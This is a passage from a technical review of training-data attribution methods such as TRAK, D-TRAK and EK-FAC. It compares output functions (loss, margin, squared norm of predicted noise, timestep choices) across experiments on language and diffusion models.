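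TRAK scores contain information that similarity does not. For one picture of giraffes, the nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, but the top TRAK examples had captions containing "a couple of animals", often without a giraffe in the image. The target's own caption didn't mention giraffes. After retraining, only Sᵢᵢ was measured, not the summed margin or the loss.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a masked language model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million short passages from the FTRACE-TREX benchmark. The passages are labelled, by people or automatically, with the facts they state. Each method had to rank the labelled sources of a fact above 300 distractors. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct source. TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09, but BM25, a standard search method that matches words, scored 0.77.

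The order was different when the researchers deleted the top 500 passages for each of 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning.

| Passages removed | Number | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's choices | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled sources | 10,780 | 12% |

The passages that state a fact are often not the ones the model needs to produce it. For example, a model might learn how to answer a question about Korea from the sentence "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian."

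The drops may be somewhat inflated, because Park and colleagues measured them against an accuracy of 100%. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and found that retraining with nothing removed lowered accuracy on such facts to about 86%.

Both of Park and colleagues' experiments compare TRAK with other methods rather than comparing output functions. They show that summed margins are good enough to find influential examples, but not that summed margins work better than the loss or any other output function.

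### What people attribute in autoregressive models

Most current chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Each token of a training document is therefore a classification problem, and the user has to decide what to measure on the query.

The usual choice is the loss. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) traces generated text with the negative log-probability averaged over the tokens in the sequence. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any differentiable function of the parameters and illustrates this with the loss summed over a set of test examples. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses the training loss for GPT-2 and the margin for other classification problems, and notes that some choices work better than others in practice. Chang and colleagues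 score factual prompts by the loss on only the answer's tokens.

A narrower output function compares only two completions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studies how models learn grammar, using pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. It first computes m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. If these two sentences were the only options, m would be the two-class margin. The study then attributes −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

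For one pair, this extra step multiplies all the scores by the same factor, 1 − σ(m), so it doesn't change the ranking. Over many pairs, it gives harder pairs, those with lower m, more weight in the total. The factor is 0.5 for a pair with m = 0 and 0.018 for a pair with m = 4.

### Loss against margin, tested directly

Chang and colleagues compared three output functions on an 8-billion-parameter autoregressive model. They ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for 5,415 factual queries and kept the rest of their method fixed. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.295 with the loss, 0.293 with the margin and 0.288 with the raw score of the correct token.

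They also took one training step on each of the top ten sentences and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. The average rise was 0.87 percentage points for both the loss and the margin, and 0.71 for the raw score.

The near tie between loss and margin is weak evidence about which is better, because Chang and colleagues applied the weighting term to each token separately. A token's margin gradient times its weight is its loss gradient, so the two methods were almost the same calculation. The raw score differs because its gradient leaves out the competing tokens.

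Their more informative result came from weighting whole sentences by 1 − p̄, as TRAK does, instead of weighting each token. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.122 to 0.001. The average weights ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 and had little effect, so the summed margin gradients themselves were close to useless in this setting.

Yu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, so that the model could have learned each fact only from the documents written for it. In one task, a made-up function always returns the same made-up token. A harder version adds decoys, one-line documents that copy the wording of the query and end in the same answer but name another function. In the last task, the model learns rules for sorting objects into two queues.

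The table shows the share of each fact's documents that a method ranked at the top, averaged over training sets of different sizes. The columns differ only in how the method treats the training documents, and all average over a document's tokens. TRAK here projects each layer's gradients separately, and EK-FAC is an influence function with approximate second derivatives.

| Task | Method | Loss | Margin times 1−p̄ | Margin |
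|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | TRAK | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Functions | Gradient dot product | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with decoys | TRAK | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Functions with decoys | Gradient dot product | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Functions with decoys | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Sorting rules | TRAK | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sorting rules | Gradient dot product | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
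| Sorting rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

On the decoy task, averaging over tokens favours the decoys because they have about 12 tokens each, while real documents have about 250. With sums instead, the margin scored 0.47 for TRAK, 0.85 for the dot product and 0.99 for EK-FAC, while the loss scored 0.01, 0.06 and 0.44. On the other two tasks, sums and averages gave almost the same results.

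TRAK's results on the plain function task provide the direct test of loss gradients that was missing for classifiers. Loss gradients do very badly, though the test measures retrieval rather than the LDS. The dot product, which uses no Gram matrix, improves even more, so the Gram matrix can't be the whole explanation here.

Yu and colleagues traced the difference to individual tokens. The loss gradient shrinks in proportion to 1−p, so a token that the model has memorized contributes almost nothing, even if it states the fact. The margin's gradient with respect to the model's raw scores keeps a length between 1 and √2 whatever p is. On the plain function task, the answer token was among a document's ten highest-scoring positions 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance with the margin, but at most 1.3 times as often with the loss. On the decoy task, the dot product scored 0.99 when averaged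 over only each document's ten highest-scoring positions, compared with 0.05 when averaged over all tokens and 0.85 when summed over them.

Weighting by 1−p̄ favoured the decoys by a factor of about 20 or more, because the model had memorized the real documents (average 1−p below 0.01) but fitted the decoys poorly (0.17 to 0.20). This is not obviously wrong as a measure of influence, because the model learns the query's format from the decoys, and removing them might well change its answers. Recall, however, counts only the documents that state the fact.

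Yu and colleagues' removal experiment avoids this problem because it measures retrained models. They used mT5-small and FTRACE-TREX again, removed 11,522 passages for each method, and compared the results with models retrained on all the data.

| Method | Drop with the usual score | Drop with the unweighted margin |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 points | 40 points |
| EK-FAC | 30 points | 44 points |
| Gradient dot product | 7 points | 22 points |

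TRAK's output function is the margin in both columns, so its entire gain comes from dropping the weighting term. For the other two methods, the change replaces the training document's loss gradient with its margin gradient, which removes the factor 1−p from each token. Some of the extra damage affects other facts. With TRAK, accuracy on other facts involving the same relations fell by 11.7 points instead of 4.2. The 8 points for ordinary TRAK are well below the 34% that Park and colleagues reported, partly because Yu and colleagues used a single model instead of an ensemble of ten.

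Differences in memorization could explain why these results differ from Chang and colleagues'. The sentences that Chang and colleagues ranked had average token probabilities of at most 0.4, so the tokens carrying a fact probably still had substantial loss gradients. Unweighted margins would then mostly add noise from predictable words. Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned models had fitted their documents so closely that the loss gradients of the important tokens were close to zero. Before scoring FTRACE-TREX, Yu and colleagues also removed the format tokens that every target shares. The model predicts these tokens almost perfectly, but the margin would have given them full weight. Neither group tested this explanation, but a user can check the average token probability of the training documents before choosing an output function.

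The choice of output on the query side remains mostly untested. Yu and colleagues kept it fixed at the margin, and the answers in their invented tasks are single tokens, for which loss and margin give the same ranking. For longer answers, the rankings can differ. Suppose a model answers "Addis Ababa" with probability 0.4 for the first word and 0.99 for the second. The loss gives the first word's margin gradient 60 times the weight of the second's, so the attribution mostly reflects why the model named that city. The summed margin weights the two gradients equally, so why "Ababa" follows "Addis" counts just as much.

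## Diffusion models: the training loss against the size of the predicted noise

The obvious output function for a diffusion model is its training loss. Zheng and colleagues first used the simple loss as both the target output and the feature output, which makes every weighting term 1. They say they discovered by luck that gradients of other functions of the predicted noise could predict the simple loss better than the loss's own gradients.

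Zheng and colleagues named the generalized method D-TRAK (diffusion-TRAK), and their main experiments use the version with the squared-norm output. In their released code, the commands that compute gradients for TRAK and D-TRAK differ in one argument, which is "loss" for TRAK and "mean-squared-l2-norm" for D-TRAK.

### Six replacements for the loss

One replacement, the ELBO, is the simple loss with the timestep-dependent factor from the likelihood bound restored. The other five summarize the network's prediction without comparing it to the added noise.

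To see how they differ, suppose an image has only two numbers, the added noise is (1.0, −1.0), and the network predicts (0.9, −1.2). The residual is then (−0.1, −0.2). The gradient of each output function is a weighted sum of the gradients of the two predicted numbers, with the weights given in the last column. The real output functions average over timesteps and noise draws.

| Output function | Definition | Value | Weights in the gradient |
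|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss | squared length of the residual | 0.05 | −0.2, −0.4 |
| ELBO | simple loss times a factor cₜ | 0.05cₜ | −0.2cₜ, −0.4cₜ |
| Squared norm | squared length of the prediction | 2.25 | 1.8, −2.4 |
| 2-norm | length of the prediction | 1.5 | 0.6, −0.8 |
| 1-norm | sum of the absolute values | 2.1 | 1, −1 |
| Maximum norm | largest absolute value | 1.2 | 0, −1 |
| Average | mean of the predicted numbers | −0.15 | 0.5, 0.5 |

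The prediction (−0.9, 1.2) would have the same squared norm, 2.25, but a squared error of 8.45 instead of 0.05. The simple loss is therefore not a function of the squared norm, so TRAK's weighting term does not exist for this output function. Zheng and colleagues left all the weights at 1.

Using the squared norm also invalidates an earlier step of the derivation. The formula for deleting an example assumes that the loss gradients sum to zero, but the gradients of the squared norm need not. The scores still measure how similar two images' gradients are, but the theory doesn't explain why that similarity should predict the loss.

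### Predicting the simple loss

The first test used CIFAR-2, here 5,000 small photographs of automobiles and horses. Zheng and colleagues trained three models on each of 64 random halves of the training set. They measured each model's simple loss on 1,000 test images and 1,000 generated images, using all 1,000 timesteps and three noise draws at each. For the features, they used 10, 100 or 1,000 timesteps and projected the gradients to 4,096 dimensions.

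The LDS values are in percent, so 22.42 corresponds to 0.2242 on the scale used for classifiers above.

| Feature output | Test images, 10 timesteps | 100 | 1,000 | Generated images, 1,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss | 10.66 | 19.50 | 22.42 | 15.46 |
| ELBO | 8.46 | 9.07 | 13.19 | 5.80 |
| Squared norm | 24.78 | 30.81 | 32.37 | 23.94 |
| Average | 24.91 | 29.15 | 30.39 | 21.48 |
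| 1-norm | 23.44 | 30.36 | 32.29 | 23.78 |
| 2-norm | 24.72 | 30.91 | 32.35 | 23.82 |
| Maximum norm | 5.22 | 11.54 | 22.25 | 15.94 |

The squared norm with 10 timesteps does better than the simple loss with 1,000, using a hundredth of the gradient computations. More timesteps greatly help the simple loss, but even with all 1,000 it remains ten points behind.

The squared norm and the 2-norm get almost the same scores because their gradients are nearly proportional. The 2-norm's gradient is the squared norm's gradient divided by twice the length of the prediction. For a well-trained network, that length is close to √3,072, or about 55, at most timesteps, so the division hardly changes the comparison between images.

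More surprisingly, the average scores within about two points of the squared norm, even though it doesn't measure the size of the prediction. Positive and negative values cancel in the average, and its gradient gives every predicted number the same weight in every image. These features must therefore work for some reason other than the size of the predicted noise being especially meaningful.

Two of the replacements, the maximum norm and the ELBO, fail. The gradient of the maximum norm comes from only one of the 3,072 predicted numbers at each timestep, which probably makes it very noisy. The maximum norm matches the simple loss only when it is averaged over all 1,000 timesteps. The ELBO does worse than the simple loss throughout. Its weighting factor is so large at the earliest timesteps that, if σₜ² equals βₜ, the first of ten evenly spaced timesteps gets almost nine tenths of the total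 weight.

### Weighting by the residual or by the prediction

The gradients of the two main candidates are

∇L_simple = E[2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀ∇ε_θ] and ∇L_square = E[2ε_θᵀ∇ε_θ].

Here ∇ε_θ is a matrix with one row for each predicted number and one column for each parameter. Both expressions are weighted sums of its rows. The simple loss weights each row by the residual, which training makes small, while the squared norm weights it by the prediction, which stays about as large as the added noise.

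For a classifier, switching from margin to loss only shortens each example's gradient, by the factor 1 − p. In a diffusion model, switching from the simple loss to the squared norm of the predicted noise also changes the gradient's direction. In the toy example above, the simple loss gives the two rows weights of the same sign, while the squared norm gives them weights of opposite signs. Two training images can therefore have similar gradients under one output function and dissimilar gradients under the other.

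Zheng and colleagues suggest that the norms retain more of the information in ∇ε_θ, and on a conference poster Zheng and colleagues ask whether the residual causes "gradient saturation". To look more closely, they mixed the two functions with a parameter η between 0 and 1, so that the feature gradient became

E[2(ηε_θ − (1−η)ε)ᵀ∇ε_θ].

At η = 1 this is the gradient of the squared norm. At η = 0.5 it is half the gradient of the simple loss, and the factor of one half doesn't affect the ranking. At η = 0 the weights are the added noise with its sign reversed.

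The LDS was lowest for the simple loss, at η = 0.5, and rose as η moved away from that value in either direction. This held with 10, 100 and 1,000 timesteps.

Writing the prediction as ε + r, where r is the residual, helps to explain the shape of this curve. The weights become

ηε_θ − (1−η)ε = (2η−1)ε + ηr.

The added noise cancels out of the weights only at η = 0.5, the simple loss, where just the residual remains. If the residual is a tenth as long as the noise, then at η = 0.6 the noise contributes a vector of relative length 0.2 and the residual one of 0.06, so the noise is already the larger part of the weights. The improvement towards η = 0 also supports the conclusion from the average that the weights don't have to come from the prediction, as long as they aren't the residual.

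### Good features, useless targets

If the squared norm makes such good features, one might also want it as the target. Zheng and colleagues tried this by measuring several outputs on the same kind of retrained models and comparing every target with every set of features. The results for CIFAR-2 test images with 100 timesteps are:

| Feature output | Target: simple loss | Target: ELBO | Target: squared norm | Target: 1-norm | Target: maximum norm |
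|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss | 19.50 | 20.54 | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| ELBO | 9.07 | 15.65 | 0.13 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Squared norm | 30.81 | 27.06 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 1-norm | 30.36 | 27.40 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Maximum norm | 11.54 | 13.53 | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.49 |

No features predict any of the norms. A user who followed the theory and chose the squared norm as both target and feature would get an LDS of 0.57%, which is close to guessing. So D-TRAK's scores don't explain the size of the predicted noise, even though they are computed from its gradients.

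Zheng and colleagues suggest that the norms depend on the training images in ways that a sum of scores can't capture. The norms may instead barely depend on the training images. Any competent model predicts noise of about the right size, whichever half of the data it was trained on, so most of the variation between retrained models may be due to chance. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but comparing models trained on the same subset with different random seeds would.

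The ELBO column repeats the main result with a different target. Gradients of the ELBO score 15.65, those of the simple loss 20.54, and those of the two norms about 27. Three mismatched feature outputs beat the matched one, so the norms' advantage isn't specific to the simple loss.

### Larger datasets and Stable Diffusion

For the main experiments, Zheng and colleagues raised the projection dimension to 32,768 and used harder data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Their subset of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has 5,000 images, and the model has 118.8 million parameters.

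ArtBench is a collection of artworks sorted by style. ArtBench-2 contains 5,000 post-impressionist and ukiyo-e pictures, and ArtBench-5 contains 12,500 pictures in five styles. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these datasets with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices, here with 25.5 million parameters. They used simple prompts such as "a romanticism painting".

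The table gives the LDS on generated images, in percent, with the simple loss as the target.

| Dataset | Simple loss, 10 timesteps | Squared norm, 10 | Simple loss, 100 | Squared norm, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5.78 | 18.82 | 15.87 | 25.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.20 | 11.05 | 10.33 | 16.11 |
| CelebA | 7.02 | 16.84 | 14.71 | 21.47 |
| ArtBench-2 | 7.78 | 24.16 | 20.02 | 26.53 |
| ArtBench-5 | 8.79 | 21.56 | 19.54 | 23.85 |

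The squared norm scores highest in every comparison, and on every dataset it scores higher with 10 timesteps than the simple loss does with 100. The standard errors are mostly well below one point. These results also hold for images that the model did not generate.

Other ways of using the loss gradients did not help. Two methods that rescale TRAK's scores, one of them by the length of each training gradient, scored 15.91 and 14.65 on CIFAR-2's generated images with 100 timesteps, compared with TRAK's 15.87. Plain dot products of loss gradients, without the Gram matrix, scored 4.03. Zheng and colleagues did not try dot products of squared-norm gradients, so their results don't show how much the new output would improve scores without the Gram matrix.

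They also compared D-TRAK with two methods that measure the effect of training images directly. The first trains 512 models on random halves of the data and, for each training image, subtracts the average loss of the models trained without it from that of the models trained with it. The second fits a regression, as in the datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues. On CIFAR-2's generated images, these methods scored 12.97 and 12.81, well below the squared norm's score with a single model and 10 timesteps. 512 models are too few to estimate 5,000 effects, and both methods were still improving as models were added.

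Averaging over several models narrows the gap between the two outputs on ArtBench-2. With one model and 100 timesteps, the LDS on held-out pictures was 28.20 for the simple loss and 31.99 for the squared norm. With eight models, the scores were 33.91 and 34.24, and the difference was smaller than the standard errors. This suggests that much of the simple loss's deficit on ArtBench-2 is noise that averaging can remove. With only 10 timesteps, however, the simple loss still scored much lower with eight models, at 16.63 against 30.21. On CIFAR-2, the gap remained even with eight models and 100 timesteps, at 28.59 against 35.42.

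### Deleting the top-scored images

All these numbers are LDS values, with a diffusion loss as the target. The removal tests compare generated images instead. For each of 60 generated images, Zheng and colleagues deleted the 1,000 training images with the highest scores, retrained the model, and regenerated the image from the same random seed. They compared the old and new images by pixel distance and by cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings. For ArtBench-2, they computed the distance between compressed encodings of the images, so its distances are on a different scale. The table gives medians.

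| Dataset | Distance, simple loss | Distance, squared norm | Similarity, simple loss | Similarity, squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5.90 | 8.97 | 0.943 | 0.881 |
| CelebA | 11.02 | 15.07 | 0.942 | 0.896 |
| ArtBench-2 | 168.37 | 187.61 | 0.840 | 0.769 |

Deleting the images selected with the squared norm had a larger effect by both measures for all three datasets. In one CIFAR-2 example, the model still drew an automobile after deleting 1,000 random images or the images selected by TRAK, but drew something between an automobile and a horse after deleting those selected by D-TRAK. Neither measure involves the simple loss, so these results are good evidence that the squared norm's advantage isn't an artefact of the LDS.

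Zheng and colleagues compared only TRAK, D-TRAK and random deletion. A useful control would have been to delete the 1,000 training images with the highest CLIP similarity to the query. They observe that D-TRAK's top images look more like the query than TRAK's do, and 1,000 images are a fifth of each training set, so deleting that many lookalikes might also change the generated image a great deal. Similarity alone can't explain D-TRAK's results, though, because CLIP similarity had an LDS of at most 4.01 on CIFAR-2's generated images.

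They also scored each training image against itself. Unusual images, which on CIFAR-2 were mostly high in contrast, scored highest, and images with many similar ones in the training set scored lowest. The inverse Gram matrix should produce this pattern with any output function, since an image's score against itself is close to the leverage in Pregibon's formula.

### Checkpoints and damping

The squared norm's advantage over the simple loss depends partly on the checkpoint, the saved model state used to compute the gradients. On CIFAR-2, CelebA and ArtBench-2, the squared norm did best at the final checkpoint, while the simple loss did best at an earlier one. On ArtBench-2, with all 1,000 timesteps and its best checkpoint, the simple loss reached about the same LDS as the squared norm.

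The results above use the final checkpoint for both output functions, which favours the squared norm. Zheng and colleagues defend this choice because finding the best checkpoint means computing the attributions many times, and often only the final model is available. It is also the model whose behaviour most users want to explain.

The damping λ matters even more. Zheng and colleagues needed a fairly large λ to get good scores from either output, partly because TRAK's Gram matrix sums over the training set instead of averaging. They tried 27 values, from 0.01 to 5 million, and reported the highest LDS for each method.

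Tuning the two outputs separately makes the comparison fair because, as with a classifier's margin and loss, the same damping λ has a larger relative effect on the output with the shorter gradients. But Zheng and colleagues tuned λ for both methods on the LDS benchmark itself, so the reported scores are what each output can achieve after someone has retrained 192 models to choose λ. For users without such a benchmark, they suggest building a smaller one or inspecting the top-scored images by eye.

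### What other groups have found

TRAK and D-TRAK have become standard baselines for diffusion models. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) runs both, changing only the output function, and *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares its method with both. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which attributes single concepts within an image, concludes from this line of work that attribution is highly sensitive to the choice of loss.

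However, a baseline called D-TRAK does not always test the squared norm. *FrED* (2026) writes D-TRAK's formula with gradients of the simple loss and adds that other functions could replace that loss. As written, that baseline is the same as TRAK, so its results would not be evidence about the squared norm.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues did the most thorough rerun so far, comparing TRAK and D-TRAK with their own method on CIFAR-2, CIFAR-10 and 50,000 ArtBench images. They considered the CIFAR models of Zheng and colleagues noticeably undertrained, because the loss at some timesteps had not converged, and they trained their own CIFAR-2 models for about four times as many epochs. Longer training should shrink the residuals further, which, judging by the checkpoint results, would hurt the simple loss's features more than the squared norm's.

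Mlodozeniec and colleagues confirmed that TRAK and D-TRAK depend heavily on damping. Park and colleagues had recommended using none for TRAK, so the default was the smallest numerically stable value. Both methods often failed completely with too little damping and lost noticeable accuracy when it wasn't tuned to the problem, so choosing the squared norm does not remove the need to tune it.

Their own method is an influence function that uses gradients of the ordinary loss and replaces TRAK's projected Gram matrix with EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation to the second derivatives. With the simple loss as the target, it had a higher LDS than D-TRAK in every setting, even when D-TRAK used the best damping from the benchmark. It also did better in removal tests on CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, where they deleted 2% or 10% of the training images and measured how much the loss on a generated image rose.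 Those tests covered only five generated images per dataset.

So loss gradients can predict the loss well with a better matrix. This doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues' comparison, which kept TRAK's method fixed and changed only the output, but its conclusion may not extend beyond TRAK. The squared norm is a good choice within TRAK but may be a poor one for methods that handle the second derivatives differently.

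Mlodozeniec and colleagues did reproduce one of the mismatches with their own method. When the target was the ELBO, using the simple loss on the query's side of the formula predicted it better than using the ELBO itself. They did not change the training images' gradients or the matrix between the two sides, whereas Zheng and colleagues had changed all three parts at once. A mismatched output on the query alone can therefore be enough to improve the scores.

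## Which timesteps to use

The simple loss and the squared norm are both averages over a thousand timesteps and any number of noise draws, so naming one doesn't fully specify the output function. Computing the simple loss at t = 1, 101, 201, ..., 901 gives a different function to differentiate than computing it at t = 1, 2, ..., 10.

The choice enters a TRAK score twice. Write gₜ(x) for the projected gradient of image x's loss at timestep t, and G for the Gram matrix with damping. TRAK averages an image's gradients over timesteps before comparing images, so the score of training image xᵢ for query x is, up to a constant,

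Σₜ Σᵤ gₜ(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ gᵤ(xᵢ),

where t runs over the query's timesteps and u over the training image's. These two sets can differ. The right values of t depend on what the user wants to explain. For a finished image, t should cover the whole range of noise levels, because the target output does. To explain a single step of the generation, such as the moment when a vague shape becomes a horse, the user needs the query's gradient at that timestep only.

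### Spending a fixed number of gradients

Computing gradients takes most of the time, because Zheng and colleagues project only once per image, after averaging. One hundred gradients per image could cover 100 timesteps with one noise draw each, or ten timesteps with ten draws each.

They split this budget in four ways on CIFAR-2, using either evenly spaced timesteps or the ones with the least noise (t = 1 to 10 for ten timesteps). The table gives the LDS on generated images, in percent, with the simple loss as the target. Column headings show the number of timesteps × the number of noise draws.

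| Feature output | Timesteps | 10 × 10 | 20 × 5 | 50 × 2 | 100 × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss | least noise | 4.58 | 5.30 | 6.52 | 8.97 |
| Simple loss | evenly spaced | 9.13 | 12.14 | 15.49 | 16.13 |
| Squared norm | least noise | 19.86 | 21.26 | 23.44 | 25.16 |
| Squared norm | evenly spaced | 22.07 | 24.39 | 25.76 | 26.02 |

In every row, using more timesteps gave better results than using more noise draws per timestep. This makes sense because each timestep has its own noise draw and every split averages over 100 draws in total, so using more timesteps covers more noise levels without reducing the averaging over noise.

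With 100 timesteps, spacing them evenly adds 7 points to the LDS of the simple loss but less than one point to that of the squared norm. On test images, the squared norm does slightly better with the least noisy timesteps than with evenly spaced ones (34.90 against 34.24), while the simple loss drops from 24.00 to 17.68. With 10 or 20 timesteps, the squared norm loses two or three points on generated images if they aren't evenly spaced, so users who can compute only a few timesteps should space them evenly for either output.

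The first 100 timesteps cover a narrow range of noise levels. At t = 100, the image's coefficient is 0.95 and the noise's is 0.32, so none of the network's inputs are mostly noise. For the simple loss, using these 100 timesteps scores slightly lower than using ten evenly spaced ones with ten draws each. The ELBO's poor results as a feature output are consistent with this, since it puts most of its weight on the same low-noise timesteps.

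Perhaps low-noise gradients do badly only because the target, the simple loss, consists mostly of noisier timesteps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used their own influence function to predict how retraining would change the loss at a single timestep, t, taking the query gradient from the loss at another timestep, t′. Losses at noisier timesteps (t′ > t) were generally good substitutes, and some gave much better predictions than the loss at t itself.

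Low-noise gradients can therefore be the worse choice even when the target is a low-noise loss. This probably also explains why the simple loss predicts changes in the ELBO better than the ELBO itself does, since both consist of the same per-timestep losses with different weights. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do not explain why the noisier timesteps predict better.

### Timesteps with long gradients

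During training, the model sees each image at one random timestep per epoch. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that an attribution method that copies this can produce misleading scores. The paper adapted TracIn, which sums dot products of loss gradients over checkpoints. To replay the training run, it computed each training image's gradient at the timestep and noise draw that the run had used for that image, and averaged only the query's gradient over many timesteps. In the double sum above, u then has a single value, which differs from one training image to the next.

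A dot product grows with the lengths of the two gradients, and a gradient's length depends heavily on the timestep. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. One training image has a gradient with length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the query's. Another has a similarity of only 0.2, but training happened to use a timestep at which its gradient has length 10. The scores are 0.9 and 2, so the less similar image ranks higher. That image will also get large scores, positive or negative, for many unrelated queries.

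Xie and colleagues measured gradient lengths in a model trained on 10,000 ArtBench images. At every checkpoint they tested, the gradients tended to be longest at the noisy timesteps. They then found the timestep that gave the longest gradient for each of 50 random training images. The closer the timestep used in training was to this one, the higher the image's gradient length ranked in the training set, with a correlation of 0.7 at one checkpoint. Models trained on other datasets also had a range of timesteps with unusually long gradients, though not always the same range.

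In another test, they took 500 training images with scores close to zero for some query and recomputed each score at the timestep with the longest gradient. The images rose an average of 4,287 places out of 10,000 when ranked by the size of their scores. This shows that the timestep matters a lot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of gradient length. If these were the 500 lowest-ranked images, even a random reshuffle would have raised them by about 4,750 places. Recomputing the scores at a random timestep would have been a useful control.

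They correct this by dividing every gradient by its length, for the training images and for the query at each timestep. The score becomes an average of cosine similarities, summed over checkpoints. For the query, this is equivalent to using another output function, a loss that weights each timestep by one over the length of its gradient.

To measure the effect, Xie and colleagues attributed 16 test images and counted how many of the top ten training images for each were distinct.

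| Dataset | Distinct images, uncorrected | Distinct images, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 59% | 90% |
| CelebA | 31% | 96% |
| ArtBench-2 | 29% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73% | 86% |

Before the correction, the same few portraits kept coming up for quite different faces. The correction fixes this, but distinct results aren't necessarily correct. Even a random ranking would score close to 100% for distinctness.

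They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of airplanes and 200 handwritten zeros, and counted how many of the 200 top-scored images for an airplane were airplanes. The correction raised this share from 84% to 95%. Random choice would give 96%, because nearly all the training images are airplanes. The correction therefore reduced the obvious error of ranking zeros high for airplanes, but this doesn't show that it picks the right airplanes. Xie and colleagues report no LDS or removal tests.

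Dividing by the length also discards information, since unusual images have long gradients for reasons unrelated to the timestep. Xie and colleagues tried removing only the part of the length due to the timestep, but found no convincing improvement. Later methods, including the Diffusion Attribution Score, also normalize gradients.

TRAK and D-TRAK largely avoid the problem when they use the same timesteps for every training image, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. No image can then get a high score just because of which timesteps it was given. Both methods also use the final checkpoint, and Xie and colleagues found that the link between timestep and gradient length weakens as training converges.

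If sharing timesteps solves most of the problem, also normalizing the gradients should add little. Zheng and colleagues tested TracIn with shared timesteps, using either its usual dot products or cosine similarities, which normalize the gradients. With 100 timesteps, normalizing changed the LDS on generated images from 3.70 to 3.30 on CIFAR-2 and from 13.85 to 14.27 on ArtBench-2, and both differences are within the standard errors. However, this method normalizes after averaging over timesteps, so timesteps with large gradients still dominate the average. Normalizing each timestep separately within TRAK could still help.

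Xie and colleagues' experiments also suggest how many timesteps to use for the query. With 50 evenly spaced timesteps, the ranking of training images had a correlation above 0.99 with the ranking from all 1,000, and the calculation took about an eighteenth of the time. With one fixed timestep, the correlation fell to about 0.73.

For TRAK with the simple loss, by contrast, increasing the number of timesteps from 100 to 1,000 raised the LDS on CIFAR-2 by about three points. The likely reason is that TRAK's extra timesteps also improve the training images' gradients and the Gram matrix, whereas Xie and colleagues varied only the query's timesteps.

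### Attributing one step of the generation

A diffusion model determines different features of a picture at different timesteps. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) studied this by stopping generation at timestep t, keeping the unfinished image xₜ, and completing it many times with fresh noise. At t = 1,000 the results can be anything the model can generate, and near t = 0 they are nearly identical. For one generated picture of a horse, the share of completed pictures that a classifier recognized as horses rose steeply between about t = 650 and t = 500, so those steps determined that the picture would show a horse.

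Their method, Journey TRAK, scores training images for their effect on the pictures that are still possible at xₜ. Completing xₜ many times would be expensive, so they use the network's immediate guess at the finished picture instead. Solving the noising formula for the clean image, with the predicted noise in place of the real noise, gives

x̂ₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ.

This guess approximates the average of all the pictures that could still result. They then add new noise to it at the same level and measure how well the network predicts that noise:

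fₜ = Σᵢ ‖εᵢ − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · x̂ₜ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · εᵢ, t)‖².

The sum runs over 20 noise draws εᵢ. Up to a constant, it is the simple loss at a single timestep, computed on the guess instead of the finished image. A low value serves as a proxy for a high probability of generating images like the guess. Multiplying the error by a mask that is 1 inside a chosen patch and 0 elsewhere limits the output to one object in the image.

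The training images' gradients still come from the ordinary simple loss, averaged over random timesteps. The influence function allows this combination because its measurement does not have to be the training loss.

The training images that Journey TRAK identifies change with the timestep. For the horse, the top-scoring images began to show horses around t = 575. After t = 500, the images with the most negative scores, which steer the model away from the final picture, also showed horses. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that by then no training image could have turned the horse into something else. The negatively scored images differed from the final picture in features that were not yet fixed, such as the horse's colour.

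They tested the scores on CIFAR-10 and on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs. They retrained models on 100 random halves of each dataset and computed the LDS at every hundredth timestep, with fₜ as the target. Journey TRAK predicted the outcome of retraining across the whole generation. Similarity between pixels or CLIP embeddings did not, although pixel similarity was competitive on CIFAR-10, especially at the noisy timesteps.

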